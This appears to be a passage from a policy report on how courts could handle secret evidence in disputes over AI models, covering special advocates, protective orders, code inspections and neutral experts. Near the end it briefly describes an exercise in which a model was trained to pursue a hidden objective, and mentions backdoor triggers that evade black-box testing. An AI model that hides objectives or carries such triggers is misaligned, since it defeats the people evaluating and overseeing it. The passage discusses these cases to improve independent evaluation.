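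The government had still not replied to the review by April 2024, when 25 special advocates, most of those practising in England, Wales and Northern Ireland, refused to accept new cases, according to the UK Human Rights Blog's *Secret Justice* (2024). The government replied six weeks later in the Ministry of Justice's *Closed material procedure* (2024). It accepted that the court rules should recognise the informal ways of clearing messages, and that special advocates should be able to make their own legal arguments based on the closed material. It also promised searchable databases of closed judgments, having first made such a promise before the 2013 act passed. Without a database, a special advocate may not know that another judge has already rejected an agency's testing method.

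The government refused to let special advocates attend settlement talks, saying that the advocates might reveal secrets and that the talks seldom concerned the closed evidence. The review's 20 recommendations had not covered expert help, so the government's reply offered none. The UK Human Rights Blog (2024) reported that almost every special advocate on the list signed a letter on 1 July expressing disappointment. But recruitment has continued, and Temple Garden Chambers' *Emilie Pottle appointed as a Special Advocate by the Attorney-General* (2025) announced one new appointment the following April.

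In one of two disputes in 2026 over the advocates' independence, a judge had ordered ministers to report future changes in a policy to the Special Advocates' Support Office. In January an appeal court found that he had been wrong to treat the office as a body in its own right. The office exists to help individual advocates in individual cases, according to 11KBW (2026), a set of barristers' chambers. So it could not permanently monitor, for example, an agency's methods for testing AI.

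The other began when government lawyers removed sensitive papers from a special advocate, who had already used them successfully in another client's case. Mr Justice Chamberlain ruled in June that an advocate may normally use closed documents only in the case they came from, according to Matrix Chambers' *Judgment on Government Legal Department removal of sensitive material from Special Advocate*. He also ruled that the advocate may use knowledge of them to point out that the government has failed to disclose something in another case. An advocate who had worked on two cases could therefore tell the court if an agency had given different accounts of the same AI test in each.

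The 2013 act protects only national security, which leaves out trade secrets and perhaps some jailbreaks. The High Court's *R (Witness IIA126) v Chair of the Independent Inquiry Relating to Afghanistan* (2026) suggests a partial solution. A public inquiry had excluded a man and his lawyers from some of its closed hearings. According to Solicitors Journal's *Witness IIA126 v Chair of Independent Inquiry relating to Afghanistan*, the court ordered a closed procedure on its own initiative and used its inherent powers to cover other sensitive material too. A judge reviewing a ban on an AI model might similarly protect a dangerous prompt that nobody had classified. But *Al Rawi* still prevents judges from doing this in an ordinary claim for damages.

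### Canada's more open approach to communication

Before 2008, the Canadian government could detain and deport a foreigner as a security risk on evidence that only a judge had seen. In *Charkaoui v Canada* (2007), the Supreme Court held that review by a judge alone violated the right to a fair hearing, because nobody could challenge the evidence on the foreigner's behalf. The court gave Parliament a year to change the law, and Parliament created special advocates in 2008.

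Mohamed Harkat, an Algerian refugee accused of links to terrorism, argued that the new system was still unfair. In *Canada v Harkat* (2014), the court upheld it but interpreted it generously. The person must receive an "incompressible minimum" of information, enough to instruct ordinary lawyers and give the special advocates meaningful guidance. If the government cannot safely provide this, it has to drop the evidence or the case. The court also told judges to be generous in letting special advocates talk to the person and to others with useful knowledge, even after the advocates have read the secret file. A judge should refuse only if the government shows a real, not speculative, risk that the conversation would reveal something harmful.

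This approach would suit AI cases better than British practice. A special advocate who wanted to ask an engineer how a type of model handles passwords could say that the question reveals nothing secret, and the government would have to prove otherwise.

Canada's 2024 foreign-interference law, Bill C-70, created a general procedure for challenging federal decisions that involve sensitive information. A judge may appoint a "special counsel" to protect the excluded party's interests in closed hearings, but does not have to. The judge must try to provide a summary that leaves the party reasonably informed, but may also rely on evidence that no summary mentions. A developer contesting a Canadian order could therefore get less protection than Harkat did, though it could argue that the constitution requires more.

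### Cleared lawyers in the United States

In American criminal courts, prosecutors can instead ask the judge to let them replace a classified document with a summary or with an admission of the facts it would prove. The Classified Information Procedures Act of 1980 allows this. Congress passed it mainly because defendants who knew secrets could escape prosecution by threatening to reveal them at trial. At trial the judge may accept the substitute only if it gives the defendant "substantially the same ability" to make a defence. If no substitute is adequate and the Attorney General still objects to disclosure, the judge can dismiss charges or rule against the government on the issue the evidence concerns.

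The defendant's own lawyers can get security clearance and read classified evidence in a secure room. A court may forbid them to discuss it with their client, but they still owe the client all of a lawyer's usual duties. They can also bring in cleared experts. In 2010 prosecutors charged Thomas Drake, an official at the National Security Agency, with illegally keeping classified documents. His defence recruited William Leonard, a former head of the federal office that oversees classification, who concluded that one of the documents should never have been classified. Prosecutors dropped the serious charges in 2011 after the judge rejected some of their proposed substitutes for classified evidence.

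The act does not apply to civil lawsuits, so a developer could use it only when facing criminal charges. The main precedent for cleared lawyers outside criminal trials comes from Guantánamo. After the Supreme Court let prisoners challenge their detention in 2008, a judge in Washington required their lawyers to hold at least a Secret clearance, read the evidence in a secure office near the city and keep its contents from their clients. Prisoners won more than half of the early cases. Then in 2010 the D.C. Circuit began telling judges to give the government's evidence more weight, and prisoners lost almost all the remaining cases. Cleared lawyers can show a judge what is wrong with a document, but this is of limited use if the judge must presume the document is reliable.

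Lawyers who pass the vetting can see the evidence only if the agency also decides that they have a "need to know". In 2009, officials found two lawyers for an Islamic charity suitable for clearance in a lawsuit over wiretapping, but the NSA still refused to show them anything. Judges are reluctant to overrule such refusals, because they regard access to classified information as a matter for the executive.

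The court that approves surveillance in intelligence cases uses outside advisers instead. In 2015, after Edward Snowden's leaks, Congress required the court to keep a list of at least five security-cleared advisers and to appoint one whenever a case raises a new or significant question of law, unless the court considers this inappropriate. The advisers may be experts in technology as well as law, and have included Ben Johnson, who co-founded the cybersecurity firm Carbon Black. In 2018, advisers helped persuade the court that the FBI's rules for searching intercepted messages were inadequate.

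The advisers do not represent the person under surveillance, and they cannot find errors in cases they are not shown. The court had no adviser when it approved the faulty applications to wiretap Carter Page, and brought one in afterwards to assess the FBI's plans for preventing similar errors. Still, a standing list of cleared technologists is closer to what an AI dispute needs than anything Britain or Canada has.

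### What a dispute over a model would need

Ouseley observed that an excluded person often has nothing useful to say about the closed evidence. Someone whose passport the government has cancelled may know nothing about a foreign agency's reports on him. A developer's staff, by contrast, trained the model, know how earlier versions behaved and have probably run thousands of similar tests. They might see within minutes that a tester had used the wrong settings.

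A bar on consulting them would delay the advocate's work even if officials approved every question. If each question took three working days to clear, and the advocate needed each answer before asking the next, thirty questions would take 90 working days, or more than four months.

However, the loss is easier to repair than in a terrorism case, because any skilled person with access to a model can find out how it behaves, whereas only AF could say where he had been on a certain evening. The most useful change would therefore be to give the special advocate a security-cleared technical adviser. Unlike a neutral expert, the adviser would work for the advocate and look for the strongest case against the test. The adviser would need the full transcripts, the exact version of the model, and enough computing time to repeat the test and try it on older models.

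British rules already let special advocates call experts, so the main obstacles are money and a shortage of experts with security clearance. Because vetting can take months, the government would have to approve a list of experts before any dispute began. A court or an independent body should choose the candidates, because an agency could otherwise fill the list with its own former testers. People who have recently built AI models like the one in dispute would be the most useful, but many of them own shares in the developer or one of its rivals.

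The developer could also do more to prepare the advocate before the advocate reads the evidence, while the two can still talk freely. Its engineers could spend a week demonstrating the model to the advocate and the adviser, and supply a list of the mistakes they would look for in a test. They could send more material later, since the rules restrict only what the advocate's side sends back. The judge could approve in advance a set of standard questions about the model's settings or the meaning of an error message, which the adviser could then ask without separate clearance.

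Some problems would still need the developer's own staff. If an agency had found an unusual way past a safeguard, perhaps only the safeguard's designers could tell whether a later version blocked it. The government could clear two or three engineers to read the closed evidence under the same restrictions as the advocate. This is plausible, since the Department of Defense had already cleared Anthropic to support Top Secret projects. But US clearances are generally reserved for citizens, and AI companies employ many foreigners. An engineer whose job depends on a clearance may also hesitate to embarrass the agency that can revoke it.

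Officials would worry about leaks. Ouseley knew of no accidental disclosure by a special advocate, but advocates are a small group of lawyers who can put a closed case aside when it ends. An engineer who has read about a secret jailbreak goes back to work on the same safeguard. Repairing the weakness might reveal what the agency knew, and leaving it alone would put the public at risk. Before the engineer opened the file, the judge would have to decide whether the developer may fix the model using what its staff learn from the evidence. If the agency insisted on leaving the weakness in place for its own use, the engineer would have to stay out of the hearing or stop working on the safeguard.

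## Protective orders and the inspection of secret software

Courts treat a company's secrets differently from a government's. If one side needs another's trade secret, an American judge normally orders disclosure and limits who may see it. In the hypothetical lawsuit between a hospital chain and an AI developer, the intelligence agency's classified test might be excluded from the case, while the developer's own test results, filters and model could be inspected.

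The judge puts the conditions in a protective order. This works best in private lawsuits and prosecutions, because a developer challenging a government ban can rarely demand evidence from the agency.

### The clauses of a protective order

The parties usually negotiate the order, often starting from a model that the court publishes. The federal court for northern California, which covers Silicon Valley, has one for cases about patents and trade secrets. It sorts secret material into three tiers. "Confidential" material can go to employees who need it for the lawsuit. "Attorneys' eyes only" material can go to outside lawyers, approved experts and the court, but not to the opposing company. The third tier adds physical security for source code, the instructions that programmers write and can read. The owner of the material chooses the tier and must justify the choice if the other side objects.

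The attorneys' eyes only tier exists because a rival's engineers could not forget what they had read when they went back to work. Courts often exclude a company's in-house lawyers too, if they help to decide its prices or products. As in a British closed hearing, the people who know most about the subject may never see the evidence. But the party's own outside lawyers do see it, and they can keep talking to their client about anything except the secret. A judge might let a hospital chain's security engineer see an AI developer's evidence, because the two companies don't compete, but would probably apply the attorneys' eyes only tier to a rival developer.

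Before an expert sees anything secret, the other side gets the expert's name, CV and a list of recent clients, and has a week to object. The Californian model order excludes anyone who has ever worked for a party or its competitors. That would rule out many of the people best able to test an advanced AI model, so an AI case would need a narrower clause, perhaps one excluding only current employees and shareholders.

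The owner puts its source code on a computer with no network connection, in a locked room. Experts can search and read the code but not copy it. They can ask for printed extracts to use in their reports and court filings, but not just to read the code elsewhere. The owner may watch them, but only to prevent copying.

The protective order also restricts what people do after the inspection. They may use the material only for this lawsuit, and must return or destroy it when the case ends. People who have read the other side's technical secrets may not help write patents in the same field for two years, and some orders bar them from developing competing products. Lawyers who want to file secret material must ask the judge to seal it, and usually file a redacted version for the public. Anyone who breaks the order risks having to pay the other side's costs or being punished for contempt of court.

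Small differences in these terms can determine whether an inspection is worth doing. After a fatal shooting in Jersey City in 2017, prosecutors used a program called TrueAllele to link Corey Pickett to a gun and a ski mask. TrueAllele estimates how much more likely a DNA mixture is if a particular person contributed to it. Pickett's lawyers wanted the source code, which the program's maker, Cybergenetics, had never shown to an outsider. *State of New Jersey v. Corey Pickett* (2021), from the New Jersey Superior Court, Appellate Division, sets out what each side proposed.

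| Subject | Cybergenetics' offer | Defence's proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Computer | Offline, supplied by the company | Offline, supplied by the company |
| Notes | Handwritten only | Notes, extracts of code and screenshots |
| Software tools | The expert could not run the code | The expert could use any necessary software |
| Supervision | A company representative and constant video recording | Lawyers would take reasonable steps to prevent disclosure |
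| Penalty | An automatic $1 million fine, and liability for all consequences | Civil and criminal sanctions |

Both sides accepted secrecy and an offline computer, and would have excluded developers of competing products. They disagreed about whether the expert could do the inspection. Nathaniel Adams, the defence's expert, said handwritten notes would not be enough to document an inspection of about 170,000 lines of code, and that he needed to run the code. He also doubted that any expert would accept the liability clause.

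The court ordered access under a protective order, reasoning that trade secret law was meant to stop competitors from stealing information, not to hide it from a defendant. Under its ruling, a defendant must show a specific need for the code, and the judge considers whether conditions on access can protect it. The trial judge would set the penalties for a breach, which could include suspending a lawyer's licence, according to the Associated Press (2021).

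### Confidentiality rings and the Dun & Bradstreet ruling

European courts use a similar arrangement called a confidentiality ring, a named group of people who may see the secret evidence. In lawsuits over stolen secrets, the EU's 2016 directive on trade secrets lets judges restrict access to documents and hearings to such a group, but the group must include at least one individual from each party as well as the lawyers. English judges also dislike shutting a party out completely, though they sometimes do it for a few documents or early in a case.

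Letting a person chosen from a party see the secret evidence would help in a dispute about an AI model, because someone who knows how the model works could respond to the evidence directly. That person would need to be an engineer who understands the test, but if the parties were rivals, the engineer would also be the most dangerous person to give access to. A judge could reduce that danger by barring the engineer from related work for a year or two.

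The EU Court of Justice has also ruled on who decides whether an algorithm should stay secret. In Austria, a mobile phone company refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because Dun & Bradstreet's automated system had rated her credit as too poor. European data protection law entitled her to meaningful information about the logic behind the decision, but Dun & Bradstreet said its method was a trade secret.

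In February 2025 the court held that the company had to explain, in terms the customer could understand, how it had actually used her data to reach the result. It could, for example, tell her how different personal details would have changed the result. It did not have to hand over the algorithm, and a complicated formula would not have been an adequate explanation. If a company claims that the required information includes a trade secret, it must show that information to a court or data protection authority, which weighs the two sides' interests in each case. Austria could not have a law that normally put the trade secret first.

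The ruling gives people a right to an explanation of automated decisions about themselves. A user might be able to rely on it if an AI developer closed their account automatically and the loss had serious enough consequences, but a hospital that doubted a model's safeguards could not. Still, under the ruling a company cannot be the only judge of its own secrecy claim, and the customer may be entitled to a useful explanation even if the algorithm stays secret.

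### What inspectors found in secret software

In New Jersey, twenty people charged with drunk driving challenged the Alcotest, a breath analyser. Its maker, Draeger, at first refused to hand over the source code. The state's supreme court had appointed a retired judge to examine the device. Without the code, he had to rely on black-box testing, which means giving a machine known inputs and checking its outputs. After four months of testimony, he found the Alcotest reliable.

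Draeger then joined the case and agreed to disclose the code. In *State v. Chun* (2007), the New Jersey Supreme Court let the drivers hire an independent software firm at their own expense. If Draeger objected to their choice and the two sides could not agree on another firm, the retired judge would choose one. The firm had 90 days to report.

*State v. Jane H. Chun, et al* (Hoens, 2008) describes what the examination revealed. When a driver's first two breath samples disagreed, the machine took a third, which gave it six readings, but the programmer had reserved space in memory for only four. The machine could therefore leave out the lowest reading and report a higher one. Draeger's own expert found this error, and the programmer, Brian Shaffer, admitted it and supplied a formula for correcting old results. Draeger had also switched off a feature that should have shut the machine down after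 a catastrophic error.

Near the end of his testimony, Shaffer, the programmer, disclosed that the software could increase the machine's alcohol reading to compensate for its aging fuel cell. Neither of the two independent reviewers had noticed this when they read the code. The court accepted the adjustment, partly because the machine had measured known samples accurately in earlier black-box tests.

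A defence expert claimed to have found thousands of programming errors, but the judges thought most of them were matters of style. They upheld the Alcotest on condition that the state corrected the software, recalculated the affected results and recalibrated the machines every six months. In 2013 drivers' lawyers complained that the state had not revised the software as ordered. The court upheld the device again, as Insurance Journal's *New Jersey High Court Upholds Reliability of Alcotest* (2013) reported. In 2018 it found that calibrating the machines without a properly certified thermometer had made results unreliable, a fault that no inspection of the code would have revealed. The finding put more than 20,000 tests in doubt.

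The New York City medical examiner's office had its own DNA program, the Forensic Statistical Tool (FST). In 2016 a federal judge, Valerie Caproni, ordered the office to show the code to the defence in a gun case, and Adams examined it. He found that the program did not follow the method described in the office's validation studies. An undisclosed function left some data out of the calculation. Experts who filed a brief in *Pickett* said the function tended to overstate the evidence of guilt. The office stood by its past results but stopped using the program.

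The protective order kept Adams from sharing the details with other defendants, even though prosecutors had used FST in many other cases. Caproni released the code in October 2017, after the news organisation ProPublica asked for it. An order that limits evidence to one lawsuit can therefore leave other people exposed to a known problem.

Most courts have refused access to TrueAllele's code. Cybergenetics' *TrueAllele Source Code* lists 14 state cases in which courts refused access and two, including *Pickett*, in which they ordered it. A federal judge in the Western District of Pennsylvania followed *Pickett* in *United States v. Lafon Ellis* (2021). Ellis later pleaded guilty, so no trial court heard what the reviewers had found.

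One of those reviewers then testified for Hunter Anderson, whom TrueAllele had linked to a gun. In *United States of America v. Hunter Ryan Anderson*, Bove (2026) wrote for the appeals court that the jury could have heard the DNA evidence even though the defence had not seen the code. Anderson's lawyers had a record of changes to the code and had been able to run TrueAllele themselves on the DNA from the gun and on about 27,000 other profiles. The reviewer identified no specific flaw from his work in *Ellis*, and Anderson's lawyers never asked the court to relax the *Ellis* protective order so that he could describe one. The public therefore cannot tell whether he had found anything important.

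The appeals court also relied on five other programs, which it said had produced similar results. TrueAllele had found the DNA 11.5 trillion times more likely if Anderson had contributed to it. Forensic Magazine's *How Courts Decide When Computer DNA Evidence is Reliable*, in which TrueAllele's developer argues for testing software instead of reading its code, gives figures for the other five that range from 1,710 to 17.2 trillion. All of them pointed to Anderson, but the highest was about ten billion times the lowest. The developer emphasizes the two most powerful programs, which both gave figures in the trillions. The results were good evidence that TrueAllele was right to link Anderson to the DNA, but much weaker evidence that its number was accurate.

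Judges also disagree about how much a code review adds. When New York's highest court upheld a conviction based on TrueAllele, a concurring opinion said that access under a protective order remained an open question in New York (New York Appellate Digest). The *Pickett* court gave weight to reports that reviewers had found errors in a rival program, STRmix. The program's makers replied that some of the briefs' statements about STRmix were incorrect (STRmix, 2021). In *State of New Jersey v. Paul Caneiro*, another New Jersey judge admitted STRmix evidence after a twelve-day hearing, observing that the defence's computer scientists called a full review essential but had not completed one for the hearing (Lemieux, 2025).

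The longest of these inspections followed a 2007 crash in Oklahoma, in which Jean Bookout's Toyota Camry sped out of control, injuring her and killing her passenger, Barbara Schwarz. NASA engineers spent ten months studying Toyota's electronic throttles for the US road safety regulator. They reported in 2011 that they had found no electronic fault that could explain such accidents, but said this did not prove that no such fault existed.

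Bookout's lawyers used a team led by Michael Barr, a software engineer, that had access to Toyota's code for about 18 months in a secure room in Maryland. Barr testified that a single corrupted bit in the car's memory could stop the program that controlled the throttle, and that the safety systems might not catch the failure. He also said that Toyota had wrongly told NASA that this memory could correct its own errors. In October 2013 a jury awarded $3 million, and Toyota settled before the jury could add punitive damages.

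Toyota denied that its software was defective, and nobody could show directly that it had failed in Bookout's car. Barr's full report stayed confidential, so other engineers could not check it. But Barr's team had more time than NASA and a strong reason to look for a fault, and it could question what Toyota had told the earlier investigators. An AI developer's assurance that independent experts found nothing wrong would be more credible if the developer disclosed how long the experts had and what it told them.

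### OpenAI's training data and chat logs

The New York Times sued OpenAI in 2023 for using its articles to train AI models, and other news organisations have brought related cases. These cases show how American courts handle an AI company's secret evidence on a very large scale, although they are not about safety.

Authors who had brought a similar lawsuit agreed in 2024 to inspect training data on an offline computer at OpenAI's San Francisco office. The Times's lawyers instead searched the data on virtual machines (simulated computers) that OpenAI controlled. In November 2024, after the lawyers had spent more than 150 hours searching, OpenAI engineers erased the work stored on one of the machines. The company recovered much of it, but not the file names and folders that made it usable. The lawyers said they had no reason to think the deletion was deliberate. OpenAI blamed a settings change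 the lawyers had requested. Anyone who inspects a model on the developer's machines could lose work in the same way, unless a neutral person keeps a backup.

The newspapers also wanted records of what ChatGPT had told its users. In November 2025 Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to hand over 20 million conversations with identifying details removed, as Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI to Produce 20 Million ChatGPT User Logs in Copyright Suit* (2025) reported. OpenAI had offered to search the logs itself and produce only the relevant ones, but Wang rejected this, according to the ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation*.

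OpenAI argued that disclosure would still harm its users' privacy. According to the National Law Review, Wang was satisfied because the sample was small compared with the tens of billions of stored logs, OpenAI would remove identifying details, and a protective order was in place. She also asked why OpenAI had removed those details from all 20 million conversations if it never meant to hand them over, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Ordered to Hand Over 20M ChatGPT Logs*. She refused to reconsider in December (Bloomberg Law, *OpenAI Again Fails to Halt Disclosure of 20 Million ChatGPT Logs*, 2025), and District Judge Sidney Stein upheld her orders on 5 January 2026. MLex's *OpenAI must produce 20m anonymized ChatGPT conversations to news outlets* (2026) quotes his finding that she had adequately balanced privacy against relevance.

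OpenAI is now using the sample as evidence. The company said in an October brief that its expert had found only 24 word-for-word copies of articles in the 20 million chats, according to PayAuthors' *OpenAI opposes the news publishers' summary-judgment motion* (2026). That is 1.2 per million, or about 12,000 in every ten billion chats if the sample is representative. The count also depends on how much text must match to count as a copy. The newspapers' experts can challenge the figure because they have the same logs, which they would not have if OpenAI had done the search alone.

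The newspapers have asked the court to punish OpenAI for allegedly deleting logs and hiding for two years that it had tools to search its data for their articles (Law360, *OpenAI Accused Of Hiding Evidence In NYT Copyright Fight*). If they are right, a party can obey an order to hand over evidence and still make that evidence needlessly hard to search. In early November the parties were still waiting for a ruling on whether the judge could decide the main copyright questions without a trial (Rijo, 2026, *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times*).

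### An order for inspecting an advanced model

A source-code room would be little use in most disputes about a withheld model. A reviewer can read the rules that programmers wrote for the Alcotest, but a model's behaviour depends mainly on its weights, which nobody can read as instructions. Experts therefore have to run the model, which Cybergenetics' terms would have prevented.

In the hospital chain's lawsuit over the model's safeguards, the judge could order an inspection on these terms:

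1. The developer keeps a copy of the disputed version, its safeguards and its settings. It records a digital fingerprint of the files, so that a neutral person can confirm that the experts tested the right ones.
2. The hospital's experts work on the developer's machines in a secure room, with no internet connection. They can type questions themselves or run their own test programs.
3. They get the model as customers used it and a second version without safeguards. Otherwise they could not tell whether the safeguards had blocked a dangerous answer or the model had never known one.
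4. They can ask the developer to measure activity inside the model or to train a copy further, and they receive the results but never the weights.
5. The system logs every session. A neutral custodian keeps the logs and a backup of the experts' work, and the developer sees them only if the judge finds reason to suspect a leak. The logs would otherwise reveal the hospital's legal strategy.
6. The custodian checks whatever the experts want to take out. Scores and ordinary notes can leave the room, but dangerous answers and working jailbreaks stay inside, where the judge can read them.
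7. The experts can question the engineers who built the safeguards, as the court questioned Shaffer about the Alcotest.

The right to run test programs would matter a great deal because testing by hand is slow. To show with 95 per cent confidence that a safeguard fails less than once in 1,000 attempts, the experts would need about 3,000 attempts without a failure. At 20 attempts an hour, testing by hand would take 150 hours. The order should also specify who pays for the computing time. Otherwise, a developer could grant access but allow too few attempts to prove anything.

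Experts could not realistically take the weights out in their notes, although losing the weights is what developers would worry about most. If the weights fill one terabyte and the custodian lets out 10 megabytes a day, which is thousands of pages of text, copying them all would take 100,000 days, or more than 270 years. A hidden network connection or a dishonest employee would be a much greater threat. Jailbreaks are harder to contain than weights, because one can fit on half a page and an expert could remember it.

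Protective orders sometimes fail. In a patent fight between Apple and Samsung, Samsung's outside lawyers failed to black out Apple's confidential licence terms in a report that dozens of Samsung employees could then read. A judge made the law firm pay about $2 million in costs. In 2006 an expert in lawsuits over the drug Zyprexa deliberately helped get sealed documents about the drug's risks to the New York Times. He later paid the manufacturer, Eli Lilly, $100,000. A payment may be a fair remedy for a leaked licence, but it cannot undo the spread of instructions for making a weapon, so a protective order in an AI case has to rely more on limiting what people can take away.

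Restricting access can also cause an inspection to miss problems. *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations* (Tlaie and Farrell, 2025) compares black-box testing to doing biology without a microscope. Such testing can miss a hidden instruction that changes a model's behaviour only when a certain phrase appears. In a 2025 exercise, Anthropic trained a model to pursue a hidden objective and gave four teams three days to find it. The three teams with access to the weights and training data succeeded, while the fourth, which could only question the model, failed. The exercise was small and did not show how much the weights and the data each helped, but it suggests that a court should not treat a clean black-box test as proof that a model has no hidden objectives.

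Tlaie and Farrell describe an intermediate level of access that lets evaluators run any analysis on a model without copying its weights. The fourth term above would allow a limited version of this. They consider on-site evaluation the best format but not yet feasible. It may be infeasible for routine evaluations of many models, but a court needs a room for only a few experts and one model, and lawyers have run such rooms for years.

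The hospital would not always need such deep access. If the dispute is about how often safeguards fail, thousands of ordinary queries would provide better evidence than a study of the model's internal activity. If the hospital alleges that the developer hid a backdoor, the judge should allow deeper access. It makes sense to begin with queries and widen access when the experts can explain what they could not test, much as the *Pickett* court required a specific need.

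A protective order in an AI case would also need a clause for emergencies. An expert who discovers a serious weakness should be able to tell the developer immediately, and the developer should be free to repair the models it still sells while leaving the copy preserved as evidence unchanged. If the developer does nothing, the expert should be able to ask the judge for permission to warn a regulator. A Florida law from 1990 already forbids courts to issue orders that conceal a public hazard. But publishing a working jailbreak could itself create a hazard, so the warning might have to describe the danger without explaining how to exploit the weakness.

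### Insiders who disclose trade secrets

A protective order helps only after someone has brought a lawsuit and knows what to ask for. An engineer at the developer may be the only person who knows about a failed test. The Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 gives such a person immunity from liability under federal and state trade secret law for disclosing a trade secret in confidence to a lawyer or a government official, solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. The immunity also covers including the secret in a court filing made under seal.

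This immunity does not cover every worry about a dangerous model, because building one may be legal. An engineer who suspected that a developer had lied about catastrophic risks would have a better claim to immunity, since California's SB 53 forbids materially false statements about such risks. The immunity does not protect someone who gives the secret to a journalist or posts it online, and it does not permit anyone to disclose classified information.

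Immunity may also come too late to spare the insider a lawsuit. In 2016 the insurer Unum sued an employee, Timothy Loftus, who had taken company documents and given them to his lawyer. Loftus invoked the new law, but a federal judge in Massachusetts refused to dismiss the trade secret claim because the court did not yet know what the documents contained or how he planned to use them. An engineer would therefore be wise to consult a lawyer before copying anything, and to take only the test report that shows the suspected violation. Someone who also copied the weights would find it very hard to show that their only purpose was to report the violation.

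## Neutral experts, special masters and technical tribunals

After leaving the secure room, the hospital chain's experts will probably report that the safeguards fail too often, and the developer's experts the opposite. The judge then has to choose between experts paid by the two sides. American judges can also appoint someone who works for neither side, and some tribunals have scientists among their judges.

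### Court experts, masters and confidentiality advisers

Rule 706 of the Federal Rules of Evidence lets a judge appoint an expert witness. The judge may ask the parties for names but can choose someone else who is willing to serve. The expert must report any findings to both sides, and either side can question the expert under oath before and during the trial.

In *Computer Associates v. Altai*, a programmer had left Computer Associates for Altai and taken code with him, which came to make up about 30 per cent of an Altai program. Altai later had other programmers rewrite that part without seeing the original. The judge appointed Randall Davis, a computer scientist at MIT, to help him compare the programs, and concluded that the rewritten version copied nothing that copyright protected. Computer Associates complained that the judge had relied too heavily on Davis, but an appeals court rejected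 that complaint in 1992.

The complaint was reasonable in general, even if it failed in that case. In a Federal Judicial Center survey published in 1993, only about a fifth of the judges who replied had ever appointed an expert under the rule. The judges who had appointed one said the outcome almost always agreed with the expert's advice. A mistaken neutral expert can therefore do more damage than a mistaken expert hired by one side, whom the judge already distrusts.

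It is also hard to find experts with no ties to either side. In 1996 a federal judge overseeing thousands of lawsuits about silicone breast implants appointed four scientists to examine whether the implants caused diseases such as lupus. They reported in 1998 finding no good evidence of it. While the panel was working, one member accepted money from an implant maker for something unrelated, and the judge kept him on.

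A judge can combine Rule 706 with a protective order when the evidence is a trade secret, but the rule is of little use after a successful state secrets claim.

A special master, appointed under Rule 53 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, does part of the judge's work. Masters can order the parties to produce evidence, hear witnesses and recommend findings. The parties can object to the master's report but do not cross-examine the master, and the judge normally decides the disputed facts afresh. The order appointing the master must state when the master may talk privately to the judge or to one party, so the judge can adapt the role to secret evidence.

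Kenneth Bass, the master who sampled the records of the failed hostage rescue in Iran, was a lawyer who had once run the Justice Department's intelligence policy office. The government tried to block his appointment, but the D.C. Circuit refused to do so in 1988. TikTok later proposed a master for its own case, but the judges did not appoint one because they decided the case on the public filings.

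But a judge cannot let a master decide the central dispute if one side objects. In 1997 a judge asked the law professor Lawrence Lessig to examine whether Microsoft had broken an agreement with the government by bundling its web browser with Windows. Microsoft objected, partly because Lessig had joked in an email that he had sold his soul by installing the browser. The D.C. Circuit ended the appointment in 1998 because the judge had delegated the main question in the case. In the hospital's lawsuit, a master could run the secure room and settle arguments about access, but would probably need both sides' agreement to decide whether the safeguards worked.

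The arbitration rules of the World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO), a United Nations agency, provide stronger protection for secrets. In exceptional circumstances, the arbitrators can appoint a confidentiality adviser, who decides whether information deserves protection and who may see it. They can also ask the adviser to report on specific questions without revealing the secret to the other party or even to the arbitrators.

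Suppose the hospital and the developer had agreed to arbitrate under these rules. The developer would give its test logs to the adviser, and the arbitrators would ask whether the safeguards had failed on more than 5 of every 100 banned requests. The adviser might report that they had failed on 8 and explain the counting method. The hospital could question the adviser about the method, but neither the hospital nor the arbitrators could check the count. This places a lot of trust in one person, and two advisers working separately would be safer. WIPO's arbitrations are private, so outsiders cannot easily find out how often anyone has used the procedure or how well it has worked.

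| | Who chooses | Who pays | Who can challenge the findings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Court-appointed expert | The judge, who may ask the parties for names | Usually the parties, in shares the judge sets | Both sides, by cross-examination |
| Special master | The judge, after hearing the parties | The parties, or a fund in dispute | Both sides, by objecting to the report |
| WIPO confidentiality adviser | The arbitrators, after consulting the parties | The parties, in shares the arbitrators set | Both sides, by comments and questions, but one side cannot see the secret |

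### Nuclear licensing boards

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has judges who are scientists. Since 1962 Congress has allowed three-member boards to hear disputes over nuclear licences. Usually a lawyer presides, and the other two members are specialists such as nuclear engineers or physicists. The commission's staff appear before the board as a party, so the board can reject their analysis. In many hearings the judges ask the questions themselves, using suggestions from the parties, and allow cross-examination only where they think they need it.

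A similar board for AI could have noticed the leaked password in the invented test of 20 networks, because a judge who had built such tests might well ask how the model got in. Unlike a witness, that judge would also vote on the decision. But a licensing board is part of the agency that issues the disputed licence, and the agency's commissioners can overturn the board's decisions.

The boards can also hear secret evidence. Details of a plant's guards, alarms and defences are often unclassified but legally protected. People who want to see them must pass a background check and show that they need the information, and a board can hold a closed hearing under a protective order. In 1980 one of the commission's appeal boards held such a hearing on the security plan for Diablo Canyon, a nuclear plant in California, and let representatives of the plant's opponents see the plan.

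A local group, San Luis Obispo Mothers for Peace, later sought a closed hearing on a different question. The plant's owner wanted to store used fuel in casks on the site, and after the attacks of September 2001 the group wanted the commission to study how a terrorist attack on the casks could affect the environment. The commission refused to consider the effects of such an attack. In 2006 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, held that the commission's reasons for refusing were inadequate.

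The commission's staff then produced a short study. It concluded that even the most severe plausible attack would probably expose the nearest resident to less than 5 rem of radiation, the yearly limit for an American nuclear worker. The public version did not explain how the staff had chosen the attacks. The group asked for a closed hearing at which people with clearance could examine the secret analysis. The commission refused because it thought even a closed hearing might lead to leaks. In 2011 the Ninth Circuit held that the law did not require such a hearing.

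The dose estimate depends heavily on which attacks the staff considered "plausible". If they had ruled out a larger aircraft or a longer assault, the true worst-case dose could be much higher, and nobody outside the government could tell. The commission had held a closed hearing about the same plant, so another was possible, but the group had no right to insist on one. An AI tribunal would have the same weakness if the agency accused of misjudging a model could decide whether the tribunal met.

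### The review of a secret cipher

In April 1993 the Clinton administration announced the Clipper chip, which would encrypt telephone calls while letting the police listen with legal authority. The government would keep a copy of each chip's key, split between two agencies. The chip used Skipjack, a cipher that the National Security Agency (NSA) had designed and classified. Secret ciphers are generally distrusted because outsiders cannot check them for weaknesses, so the government invited a few cryptographers to examine Skipjack and publish their conclusions.

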